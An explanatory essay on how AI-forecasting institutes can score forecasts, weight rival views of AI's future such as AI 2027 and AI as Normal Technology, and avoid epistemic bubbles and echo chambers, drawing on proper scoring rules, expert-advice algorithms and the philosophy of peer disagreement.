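# How forecasters can choose among competing views of the future, and how a research institute can avoid an epistemic bubble

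## Why choosing between views of the future is hard for an institute

A view of the future is a set of connected beliefs about how the world will develop that yields probabilities for many separate questions. Institutes that study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much weight to give each of several rival views, since the choice affects which problems they work on and what they advise governments and companies to do. The methods for deciding come partly from statistics, which provides ways to score forecasts, and partly from psychology and philosophy, which study how groups handle disagreement. All of these methods are hard for institutes to apply because institutes are often small, many of their staff joined because they already found some view convincing, and the events that would show which view is right may be decades away.

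In April 2025 two groups published long accounts of where AI is heading. One, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to transform the world within about a decade. The other, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* and expects its effects to spread gradually. Both groups look at the same benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. Later that year the groups wrote an essay together in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it they agree that AI systems will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and that early 2029 will probably look much like 2025. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor think people will outperform the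 best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

This agreement makes it harder to choose between the two views. If both groups put 90% on an event, seeing it happen does not change the odds between their views, and neither would a hundred more events to which both gave the same probability. The dispute was still open a year later, when Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as his fundamental question.

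### Why the usual tests give little help

The usual way to test forecasters is to collect many of their forecasts and check how often they were right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, explain why this doesn't work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI would arrive only once, and it had not arrived when they wrote, so nobody had a track record of forecasting it. Track records on other questions are a weak substitute. Someone can accurately forecast next year's benchmark scores, where the question has a date and a number, and still be badly wrong about a loosely defined event decades away.

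Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its technology roadmaps around it, and Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace. A forecast of fast AI progress might similarly help fulfil itself by attracting money and talent. A forecast of disaster might prompt rules that prevent the disaster, which would make the forecast look wrong even though it was useful.

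Even hindsight may not show which view of the future was right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact. They point out that the two camps already disagree about things that can in principle be measured now, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. People also often misjudge which news bears on the dispute. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the normal-technology essay surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so they think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. But this means that news about capabilities, which people watch most closely, can hardly count against their view, so it has to be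 tested mainly by how fast AI is adopted.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against hedging by picking a position between competing views, because each view's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence are closely connected, and a mixture can easily contradict itself. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be wrong wholesale. If one view implies an 80% chance of some upheaval by 2035 and another implies 2%, a forecaster who finds them equally credible should say 41%, but should prepare for two very different worlds rather than a single moderate one.

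More information may not bring people into agreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their review synthesises published work, and language models drafted most of it before the staff checked it, so this finding is better read as an informed impression than as a measurement. It fits the *AI 2027* case, where having the same data and most of the same short-run expectations did little to reduce the disagreement.

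### What a good forecasting record consists of

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and about 70 happen, she is well calibrated. If only 50 happen, she is overconfident.

However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose that 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but he has given nobody any idea which events to expect. Another forecaster says 90% for twenty of the events and 15% for the other eighty, and 18 of the twenty and 12 of the eighty happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her probabilities also separate the events that happen from those that don't, which is called resolution. People on either side of the AI dispute could build up good calibration and good resolution on questions that both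 sides answer alike, but an institute lacks resolution on the questions that divide them.

Forecasters also differ in where they start. A team that lists the chapters of a planned report and adds up the weeks may conclude that it will finish in six months. That is an inside view, a forecast from a model of the particular case. An outside view is a forecast from how often similar cases turned out a given way. If only one of the team's last ten reports took six months or less, the outside view is that the new one has a 10% chance of being finished in that time.

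With AI, the outside view depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and if AI is like electricity, a transformation within ten years looks unlikely. Somebody who groups AI with the few changes that altered the rate of economic growth will start from a different base rate, drawn from far fewer cases. Both camps also use the inside view, so their disagreement is not simply between the inside view and the outside view. *AI 2027* relies on a mechanism in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates. Narayanan and Kapoor propose a chain of slow steps between a new capability and its effects on society, and they use past technologies to support it.

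### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Besides the difficulties a lone forecaster would face, an institute has one that comes from who its staff listen to. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a network whose coverage is inadequate because its members have left out relevant voices, perhaps unintentionally. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust each other much more than they trust outsiders, because they have come to see outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest. To belong, members must share a set of core beliefs that includes or implies this distrust.

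Poor coverage is a fault of the network, not of the people in it. Nguyen imagines having a network of only intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art but might miss his country's slide into fascism.

Bubbles also make people too confident. Agreement is normally a good reason to believe something more strongly, but if I choose my advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet, their agreement about it should count for far less. Nguyen holds that this is true even if each of them reached the belief independently, because my way of choosing them guaranteed that they would agree. Suppose six researchers each have an independent 60% chance of picking the better of two views. If all six pick the same one, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11. If an institute hired the six because they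 held that view, the factor is 1. Real institutes presumably fall somewhere in between.

Agreement among people who rely on each other's judgment can still be evidence, depending on how they came to agree. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the specialists who did, and Nguyen accepts that the number of scientists who agree carries weight.

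The two conditions need different remedies. People in a bubble have no particular reason to distrust the voices they are missing, so hearing those voices can be enough. In an echo chamber, exposure does nothing or makes things worse, because members often hold beliefs that predict the criticism. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. If members think outsiders are 95% likely to scoff whether or not the group is right, scoffing gives them no evidence either way. When it comes, they have slightly more reason to trust whoever predicted it.

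An outsider therefore has to win some trust before any argument can work. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi, who became a young star of white nationalist radio. Black left the movement after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. This is one case, and Nguyen says he doesn't know how people could build such trust reliably. His paper is mainly a conceptual argument, and the empirical work he draws on most is about audiences of conservative American talk radio, who are very different from the staff of a research institute. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a seminar series with outside critics is a sensible cure for a bubble, but in an echo chamber it might only convince the staff that critics never understand the argument.

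### How an institute drifts

Epistemic bubbles form easily by accident. Nguyen thinks echo chambers are probably the work of people who want power over what others believe, though he doesn't claim they must be. He allows that well-meaning people could also create them in what he calls a cognitive island, a subject (possibly ethics or aesthetics) in which no empirical method can check whether a supposed expert really is one. Forecasts about 2045 seem to be in a similar position, at least until some of the outcomes are known. Without a track record, a researcher has to judge other people's competence partly by whether their conclusions seem sane, and conclusions close to one's own usually do. A group could in this way go from not hearing its critics to discounting them, without anyone intending it.

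Forethought's *Careers* page illustrates the first steps. It describes Forethought as a research non-profit that takes seriously the possibility of extremely rapid change driven by AI. This description is honest and useful to applicants, but it also filters them, because people who think the premise is silly are unlikely to apply.

Staff at Forethought have discussed the result frankly in public. In autumn 2025 the institute had nine people, six of them researchers, and was hiring. Lizka wrote in *a personal take on why you should work at forethought maybe* that the team's range of worldviews felt too narrow, and added in the comments that much of the work builds on models partly borrowed from a small cluster of AI thinkers. A colleague replied that most of the team did hold views similar to that cluster's, but mostly not because they deferred to it. On Nguyen's argument, if similar views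 are part of what brought people to the institute, their agreement should still count for less, however each of them came to those views.

A research fellow six weeks into the job worried that the institute was "a bit of an echo chamber" and hoped that people who disagreed with its consensus would apply. Nguyen would call this an epistemic bubble rather than an echo chamber, because the other voices are missing but nobody has discredited them. Another colleague pointed to plenty of disagreement within the team, for instance over the risk that AI systems seize power. That disagreement has some value, but arguments that start from a shared premise don't test it.

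An institute can end up with few critics on its staff even if nobody excludes them. One member of staff agreed with Lizka that people who think badly of Forethought's work probably won't want to apply, won't get hired or won't enjoy the job. Those who stay may also adjust in small ways. Lizka describes feeling drawn towards projects that colleagues would approve of, while being unsure whether they would. These are impressions from one tiny institute whose staff were trying to widen its range, and they don't show that any forecast went wrong.

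Similar pressures act between organisations. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Shared reading would have the same effect, as would a funder that supports several institutes because it finds their view of the future plausible. Funding can also affect the evidence that forecasters share. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced how its model o3 had performed.

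### Two tasks, and why one limits the other

An institute has to weigh the views it knows about. It also has to find its own errors, including views it has never heard or has dismissed too quickly. Failing to find these errors limits how well it can weigh competing views.

Suppose the staff of an institute consider two views, A and B, and give them weights of 80% and 20%. Then something happens that had a probability of 10% under A and 5% under B. The standard way to update is to multiply each weight by the event's probability under that view, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 100%. This raises A's weight to 89%. The staff have correctly become more confident in the view they already favoured, even though the event was unlikely under both views.

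If there were also a view C that gave the event 60%, and the staff had started with 72% on A, 18% on B and 10% on C, they would have ended with about 51%, 6% and 43%. In a bubble they never hear of C, so its weight is zero and no evidence can raise it. In an echo chamber they may know about C but think the people who hold it are not worth listening to. If they start C at 0.1% and divide the rest between A and B in the same proportion as before, C is still below 1% afterwards. The arithmetic is correct in all these cases, and better scoring would not have helped. The staff also choose which questions to score and which past cases count as similar, so an error they share can affect those choices too.

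Evidence on how to weigh views comes from formal results about scoring and combining forecasts, the track records of earlier forecasters, AI forecasts that have resolved, and surveys and structured debates among people who disagree. Evidence on how a group finds its own errors comes from laboratory experiments on dissent, institutes that invited or paid outsiders to criticize their work, and what is known about how forecasting institutes hire, raise money and publish.

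## Scoring forecasts and weighing rival views by their record

To weigh rival views by their record, an institute first needs a way to score single forecasts, and nobody should be able to improve her score by misstating what she believes. The most obvious penalty, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), rewards forecasters for pretending to be certain. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30, the lowest she can expect, if she says 100%.

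The meteorologist Glenn Brier fixed this in 1950 by squaring the distance. The penalty for one question is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is the outcome, and the Brier score is the average penalty over all the questions. Lower is better. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p, her expected penalty for saying q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

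The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and this holds only when q = p. Some scores give a weaker incentive for honesty. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) gives the example of counting how often a forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%. She gains nothing by lying under that count, but forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

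The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens 5% of the time, and one forecaster always says 0.1% while another always says 20%. The first has the better Brier score (0.050 against 0.070), but the second has the better log score (0.29 against 0.35), because the log score penalizes the first forecaster so heavily when the event does happen. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of score has to depend on what the forecasts are for. An institute that worries about rare catastrophes has a reason to prefer the log score.

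### What a Brier score consists of

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Calculating calibration error and resolution starts with grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between how often a group's events happened and how often all the events happened (the base rate), averaged the same way. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is also the Brier score of someone who states the base rate every time.

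*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the split in two steps. First, the Brier score equals the calibration error plus the variation in outcomes that remains among questions with the same stated probability. Second, that remaining variation equals the total variation in outcomes minus the resolution, which is the part that the stated probabilities account for.

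The earlier forecaster who said 90% for twenty events and 15% for the other eighty has a calibration error of zero. Her resolution is 0.09 and the uncertainty is 0.21, so she scores 0.12. The forecaster who said 30% every time scores 0.21.

Overconfidence can cancel out knowledge. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of event, with true probabilities from 5% to 55% in steps of 10 points. She states all of these correctly except the last, for which she says 100%. Her resolution is 0.029, but her calibration error is 0.034, so her score is about 0.215. Someone who always forecast the base rate of 30% would get a better score of 0.21.

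Measuring these parts well takes a long record. Siegert simulated this forecaster 100 times, with 250 forecasts each time. The standard deviation of the estimated calibration error was about 0.012, over a third of the true value, and the usual estimates of both calibration error and resolution were slightly too high on average. An institute with forty resolved questions would get much less precise estimates. It would also have to decide which forecasts to group together, since few would share the same probability. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that other strictly proper scores can be split in a similar way. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* reports, however, that statisticians still disagree about the exact form of the parts.

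Comparing two forecasters also requires that they answer the same questions. Someone who answers only questions with a 2% base rate, and always says 2%, will score about 0.02, while someone who says 50% about coin tosses will score 0.25 even though she is no worse a forecaster. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score this matters less as independent forecasts accumulate. It's safer to give people with rival views the same questions.

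### How many questions a comparison takes

Suppose forecasters A and B hold rival views. A says 80% on every question, B says 60%, and the events happen 80% of the time. A's expected Brier score is 0.16 and B's is 0.20. Each always gives the same number, so neither has any resolution, and the whole gap of 0.04 is B's calibration error.

On a single question, the gap between A's and B's scores is mostly luck. A's penalty is lower by 0.12 when the event happens, but higher by 0.28 when it doesn't. A's advantage averages 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.16/√n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors after 64 questions. Twenty percentage points is a large disagreement. If B said 75% instead, it would take 1,024 questions.

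Likelihood ratios are another way to compare A and B. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in A's favour by 80/60, or 1.33, and each event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 20/40, or 0.5. On average, the natural log of the odds grows by about 0.092 per question. Odds of 20 to 1 have a natural log of 3.0, so the average log odds reach that level after about 33 questions.

This test needs 33 questions rather than 64 because 20 to 1 is a looser standard. Requiring the log odds to be two standard errors above zero would take about 74. After 33 questions the odds will exceed 20 to 1 only about half the time, and about one time in nine they will favour B.

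### Weighting whole views

The staff can use the same ratios to weight whole views, starting from prior weights and repeating the earlier multiply-and-rescale update for each question. If they started at 4 to 1 against A's view and the record favours it by 20 to 1, they end at 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%. The logarithm of the total ratio is the difference between the two views' total log scores, so scoring views by the log score and updating their weights are the same calculation. For the next question, the staff forecast with the weighted average of the views' probabilities. This resembles pooling the probabilities of several people, though people can copy each other's errors.

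The method is attractive to an institute because a view that does well on questions about 2026 also gains weight on questions about 2045. But that added weight is justified only if the view's short-run and long-run forecasts rest on the same assumptions. Suppose a view has a good record because its short-run forecasts extrapolate benchmark trends, while its claims about 2045 depend on how fast companies reorganise. Then the record mainly supports the extrapolation, and a rival view that uses the same extrapolation should get the same credit.

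The weights can also become extreme when every view is wrong. Suppose that the events in the example happen 70% of the time, so A and B both miss by ten points. After 100 independent questions, there is still nearly a 40% chance that the odds will favour one of them by more than 50 to 1. Multiplying ratios only compares how well the listed views did on these outcomes, and the result can look decisive when the difference between them is mostly luck. So an institute should also check whether the leading view is itself calibrated.

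### What a mixture guarantees

Even when no view is true, Bayesian weighting limits how much worse the forecasts can score than the best view. Suppose the staff start with equal weights on N views, update them as above and forecast with the weighted average. The mixture's total log penalty is then at most ln N more than the best view's. To prove this, we multiply together the probabilities the mixture gave to the actual outcomes. The result equals the average of the corresponding products for the N views, so it is at least 1/N of the largest. The total log penalty is minus the logarithm of this product, so a factor of 1/N adds at most ln N.

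With four views that start with equal weight, the best one can beat the mixture by at most 1.39 in total, however long the record gets. Over 100 questions, that is at most 0.014 per question. The bound holds for any outcomes, even if the questions are correlated or an adversary chooses the answers. The proof requires a fixed list of views, each giving a probability for every question before the answer is known. With unequal starting weights, a view that starts at weight w can beat the mixture by up to ln(1/w), which is 4.6 for a weight of 1% and unlimited for a weight of zero.

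*Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) describes a result by Vladimir Vovk that such a constant bound is possible only for certain penalties, called mixable. The Brier score is one of them. In *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, Vovk and Zhdanov (2007) give an algorithm whose total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln N, and prove that no method can guarantee a smaller gap. They add up the squared errors on both outcomes of a yes-or-no question, which doubles the usual score, so on the usual scale the bound for four views is half of ln 4, or about 0.69. Their algorithm turns the weights into a forecast with a special formula instead of the plain weighted average.

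They tested the algorithm on 10,087 tennis matches, with four bookmakers as the forecasters. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker, even though some bookmakers did badly. The results looked the same when they didn't update the weights between matches played at the same time, which is encouraging for an institute with many questions open at once. But they had thousands of clear outcomes from four years of tennis, and no institute can expect that many about the effects of AI.

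An institute may also care about losses that aren't forecasting scores, such as months of work on a problem that turns out not to matter. For these it can use Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. After each round, Hedge multiplies a view's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η controls how quickly the weights respond. The institute then picks one view to follow at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the loss from dividing effort between views is the weighted average of their losses, the institute can instead divide its effort in proportion to the weights. The Bayesian weights are the special case in which the loss is the log penalty and η is 1 (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, 2013).

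Following whichever view has done best so far works well if every round resembles the last, but it can fail badly. De Rooij and colleagues give a case with two views whose losses alternate, so the leader always does badly in the next round. Over T rounds, a forecaster who follows the leader loses about T/2 more than the better view. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and T is known in advance, Hedge with η = √(8 ln N / T) has an expected total loss at most √(T ln N / 2) above the best view's.

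This guarantee is weak for short records. With two views and 64 rounds, it allows an excess of 4.7, or 0.074 per round, which is nearly twice the gap between A's and B's Brier scores. The allowance falls to 0.04 per round only after about 217 rounds. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual excess would often be smaller.

All of these bounds compare a mixture with the best view on the list, and only on questions that someone has scored. If all four views are bad, the mixture can satisfy its bound and still be bad. The bounds also don't cover a question about 2045 whose answer nobody will know for two decades.

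### Where the record gives little help

The biggest problem for the AI dispute is still that the rival views largely agree about the near term, which keeps likelihood ratios close to 1. Sarma and colleagues give an example from productivity statistics. Little effect should have appeared so far if AI will spread slowly, but also if firms must spend years reorganising before a large transformation shows up in the statistics. They think this may make the dispute about the speed of adoption hard to settle bit by bit. They also report that people who think current methods can scale up to AGI and people who doubt it both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle really new kinds of task.

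An institute can therefore save effort by choosing questions on which the views disagree most. If one view gives an event 80% and another gives it 20%, and one of them is right, that question provides about as much evidence as nine questions on which they give 80% and 60%. The staff can calculate this before any question resolves. If the ratio of the views' probabilities is near 1 for every question they can think of, they know that waiting for more results will not decide between the views.

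Correlated questions make a record look longer than it is. Suppose that for each of five benchmarks, one view gives a 60% chance that AI systems will beat a target score, and another gives 30%. If the systems beat all five, multiplying the ratios gives 32 to 1 in favor of the first view. But if the five scores always rise together, there was only one question, and the ratio should be 2 to 1. The correct method is to multiply the ratios using the probability each view gives to each result, given the results before it.

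If every pair of questions in the earlier example had a correlation of only 0.1, 64 questions would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more such questions would never bring the total above ten. Questions about AI share many causes, such as the supply of chips and the flow of investment, so I expect some correlation in most lists, though nobody has measured it for the lists that institutes use.

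Some views are too vague to score. According to Sarma and colleagues, past predictions about AI timelines were mostly informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. Readers can try to turn a vague view into numbers afterwards, but they may disagree about which numbers fit. Suppose an essay says that some development "could well happen", and fair readers take this to mean anything from 20% to 60%. If a rival view said 40% and the event happens, the ratio of the essay's probability to the rival's is anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so we can't tell which view the event supports. If we leave out the vague questions, an author can protect a view by being vague wherever it might fail. The best solution is to get people to commit to numbers in advance.

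People also revise their views, and they should. Sarma and colleagues mention Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who in late 2025 moved his estimate for AGI from around 2027 to around 2030, and they call such revisions healthy. But revisions can distort scores. Suppose a view gave 5% to something that happened, and its revised version would have given 50%. Scoring the revised version at 50% makes its weight ten times what it should be, based on a forecast that nobody made. An institute can avoid this by dating each forecast and scoring the probability given at the time. The revised view then starts with the old one's reduced weight and is scored on its own forecasts from that point on. A view that included a rule for updating from the start is different, because revisions that follow the rule are part of what the view predicted.

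### Acting when no result separates the views

When no resolved question separates the views, an institute can report what each one implies instead of only publishing an average. If a fast view implies an 80% chance of an upheaval by 2035 and a slow view implies 2%, readers learn more from those two figures and the weight given to each view than from the 41% average. They can also apply their own weights. This keeps the disagreement visible, but someone who has to set a budget still needs to choose.

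One approach, robust decision making, is to look for actions that do tolerably well under several views. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AI policy. Their suggestions for government include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They distinguish these from policies that make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements or waiting to see what happens to jobs.

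Suppose an institute can take on one of three projects, with the made-up values below. The "secret fast" view is that change happens quickly but inside companies, where outsiders can't see it.

| Project | Fast view | Slow view | Secret fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for rapid change | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Study slow adoption | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Track public indicators | 6 | 5 | 0 |

If the staff list only the first two views, tracking looks like the safe choice because it falls at most 4 short of the best project, while the others can fall 8 or 10 short. If they add the secret fast view, tracking can fall 9 short, and preparing for rapid change has the smallest worst-case shortfall. The choice of project therefore depends on whether they list the third view, even though nobody has stated a probability.

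Robust decision making still depends on the weight given to each view. With only the first two views on the list, tracking has the highest expected value if the fast view's weight is between 33% and 56%. Someone who thinks the fast view is 90% likely would give up a lot of expected value by choosing tracking. Part of the choice is therefore made when forecasters decide which views to list and how seriously to take each one.

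Large donors have a related method called worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Worldview Diversification* why the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy did this. He defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the global poor or improving the lives of farm animals. His main argument is about diminishing returns. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on one worldview, and 1 unit if spent on any of nine others. If spending ten times as much on a worldview only doubles the good done, putting the whole budget into the best one produces 10 units, while splitting it evenly produces 14.

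Karnofsky accepts that the argument has limits. If one worldview is 10,000 times better than the others, even a small chance that it's right could justify backing it alone. He also estimated that for causes such as AI risk, strongly diminishing returns set in only above tens of millions of dollars a year. An institute with nine staff spends far less than that, and splitting its people four ways might leave four projects too small to finish. Karnofsky's argument about keeping options open seems to apply better to a small institute, since a group with one person working seriously on a rival view can expand that work quickly if the evidence changes.

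*Worldview Diversification*, the current account from the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, puts more weight on a moral argument that worldviews may disagree so deeply about what matters that no common scale can compare them. That argument applies less well to views of the future. The fast and slow views of AI disagree mostly about facts, so forecasters could in principle compare them on a shared set of questions, though the answers may come too late to be useful.

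Coefficient Giving lists four broad worldviews, but says that the list is not exhaustive and that it has no precise formula for balancing them. So diversification also leaves the list and the weights to judgment. The weights can even depend on how people divide the views. Suppose a group splits its effort equally between a fast view and a slow view. If it then divides the fast view into two variants and gives all three views equal shares, the fast side's share rises from a half to two-thirds without any new evidence.

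I think the objection is correct, but it doesn't make these methods useless. In the table's two-view case, a group that disagrees about whether the fast view deserves 35% or 55% can still agree to track public indicators. The staff need to argue about the weights only when the answer would change what they do. Adding views also does little harm to a forecast, since going from four equally weighted views to five raises the limit on the mixture's total log penalty by only 0.22. Funding a fifth project is much more expensive, so an institute can reasonably keep more views in its forecasts than it can afford to work on.

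## Deference, pooling and the errors a group shares

The staff who set an institute's weights on rival views will often disagree. Two researchers might have read the same evidence about AI for years and trust each other's judgment, yet one puts 80% on a major upheaval by 2035 and the other puts 40%, and neither moves after a long argument. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and for about two decades they have argued over whether disagreement alone should change a peer's mind.

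### Disagreement between equals

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which a person who disagrees with a peer should think the two of them equally likely to be right. His main argument is about two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one friend could reasonably be 70% confident, each time they disagree, that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right about seventy times and her friend about thirty, so she must be the better judge. But she has only compared her friend's answers with her own, which can't show who is better.

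Elga's view still allows a person to dismiss absurd answers. It bases a diner's confidence in her own answer on how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before working on the question, given what she later learns about the circumstances. If she works out that each person owes $28 for a modest meal and her friend says $280, she can favour her own answer, because she would have said in advance that an answer she finds crazy is probably wrong.

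One worry is that people would have to suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga replies that they have fewer peers than they suppose. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion and needn't give Beth's opinion equal weight. The people we count as peers on a controversial issue mostly share our views on related issues.

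Because of this reply, the equal weight view protects only weakly against an epistemic bubble. Staff who expect AI to automate AI research could discount a sceptic because they think she is also wrong about how well current methods scale and how fast companies adopt technology. Elga even accepts that if an adviser has been wrong often enough about related matters, her disagreement should make us more confident. Members of Nguyen's echo chambers treat outsiders much the same way. Elga does say that everyone should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that when a disagreement is shallow enough to leave common ground, his view requires far more deference than most people show. The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor agree about most of the near term, so they have some common ground from which to judge each other.

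Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. He imagines two people whose shared evidence supports 30% confidence in a claim, but who misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They split the difference, and on the equal weight view 80% is now the reasonable level of confidence for them, however badly they both read the evidence. Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is that people should consider both the original evidence and how their peers read it. A mathematician with a valid proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, because she can make mistakes, but the proof itself is still very strong evidence. Her colleagues' opinion outweighs it only when the whole profession has independently rejected the proof.

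People who have misread the evidence usually can't tell. Each of the two researchers thinks the other misread it, so they can't apply a rule that whoever read it correctly should move less. Kelly grants that people are imperfect judges of whether they have reasoned well, but he denies that they can't judge it at all. He adds that the horse-race argument only works against a policy of always favouring oneself, which he rejects too. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly's challenge by arguing that something close to equal weight must still be right.

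The two positions may not differ much in practice for forecasts about 2045. Nobody has anything close to a proof of such a forecast, and Kelly accepts that peers' opinions should outweigh the original evidence when that evidence is slight compared with the number of peers who have given an opinion. He assumes, though, that the peers formed their opinions independently.

### How far modesty should go

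*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than Elga, arguing that in nearly all cases a person's confidence should follow the balance of opinion among her peers and the experts, with her own conviction counting no more than any other peer's. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees he would expect smaller errors than if he favoured either of them. Lewis thinks Adam should also say 60%, since he too knows that they are equally good judges. Having looked at the leaves doesn't give Adam a reason to favour his own estimate, because what he saw is already part of why he said 80%.

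Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that a good reasoner uses everything she knows, including what she knows about her own methods. He thinks modesty would make her ignore most of this and treat herself as a typical member of some broad class, such as people who think they reason well, and that this leads to absurd results. If people are dreaming during a third of the moments when they believe they are awake, a modest reasoner would have to think there is a 33% chance that she is asleep now. A modest atheist would have to move a long way towards believing in God, because most people do. Anyone who rejects these conclusions is using her own judgment about when to defer.

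Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounts the world's believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and he gives more weight to well-informed people, who tend to be atheists. This is fair, but it takes a lot of judgment, and Lewis admits that choosing whom to defer to can start to look like working on the question itself. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that no vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Someone forecasting the effects of AI has to choose among machine-learning researchers, economists, historians of technology and professional forecasters, and it isn't obvious which field the question belongs to.

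Yudkowsky also argues that experts can all be wrong for predictable reasons, if nobody who could correct the mistake would gain from doing so. He thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was such a case. Lewis answers that a good explanation of why experts fail doesn't make the critic any more reliable, since she may share their biases and know less. His impression, not based on a count, is that the contrarians he has watched do better than chance but are still wrong more often than not. Yudkowsky warns, in the chapter *Living in an inadequate world*, that sloppy thinkers will find broken institutions wherever they look. He also says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperform others. Both men therefore treat track records as relevant, but neither offers a systematic one.

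The equal weight view may also undermine itself. Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) that not everyone believes it, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. Lewis makes an exception for the rule about modesty itself and admits that this is inelegant. The puzzle matters less to an institute that only wants to know whether averaging makes its forecasts more accurate.

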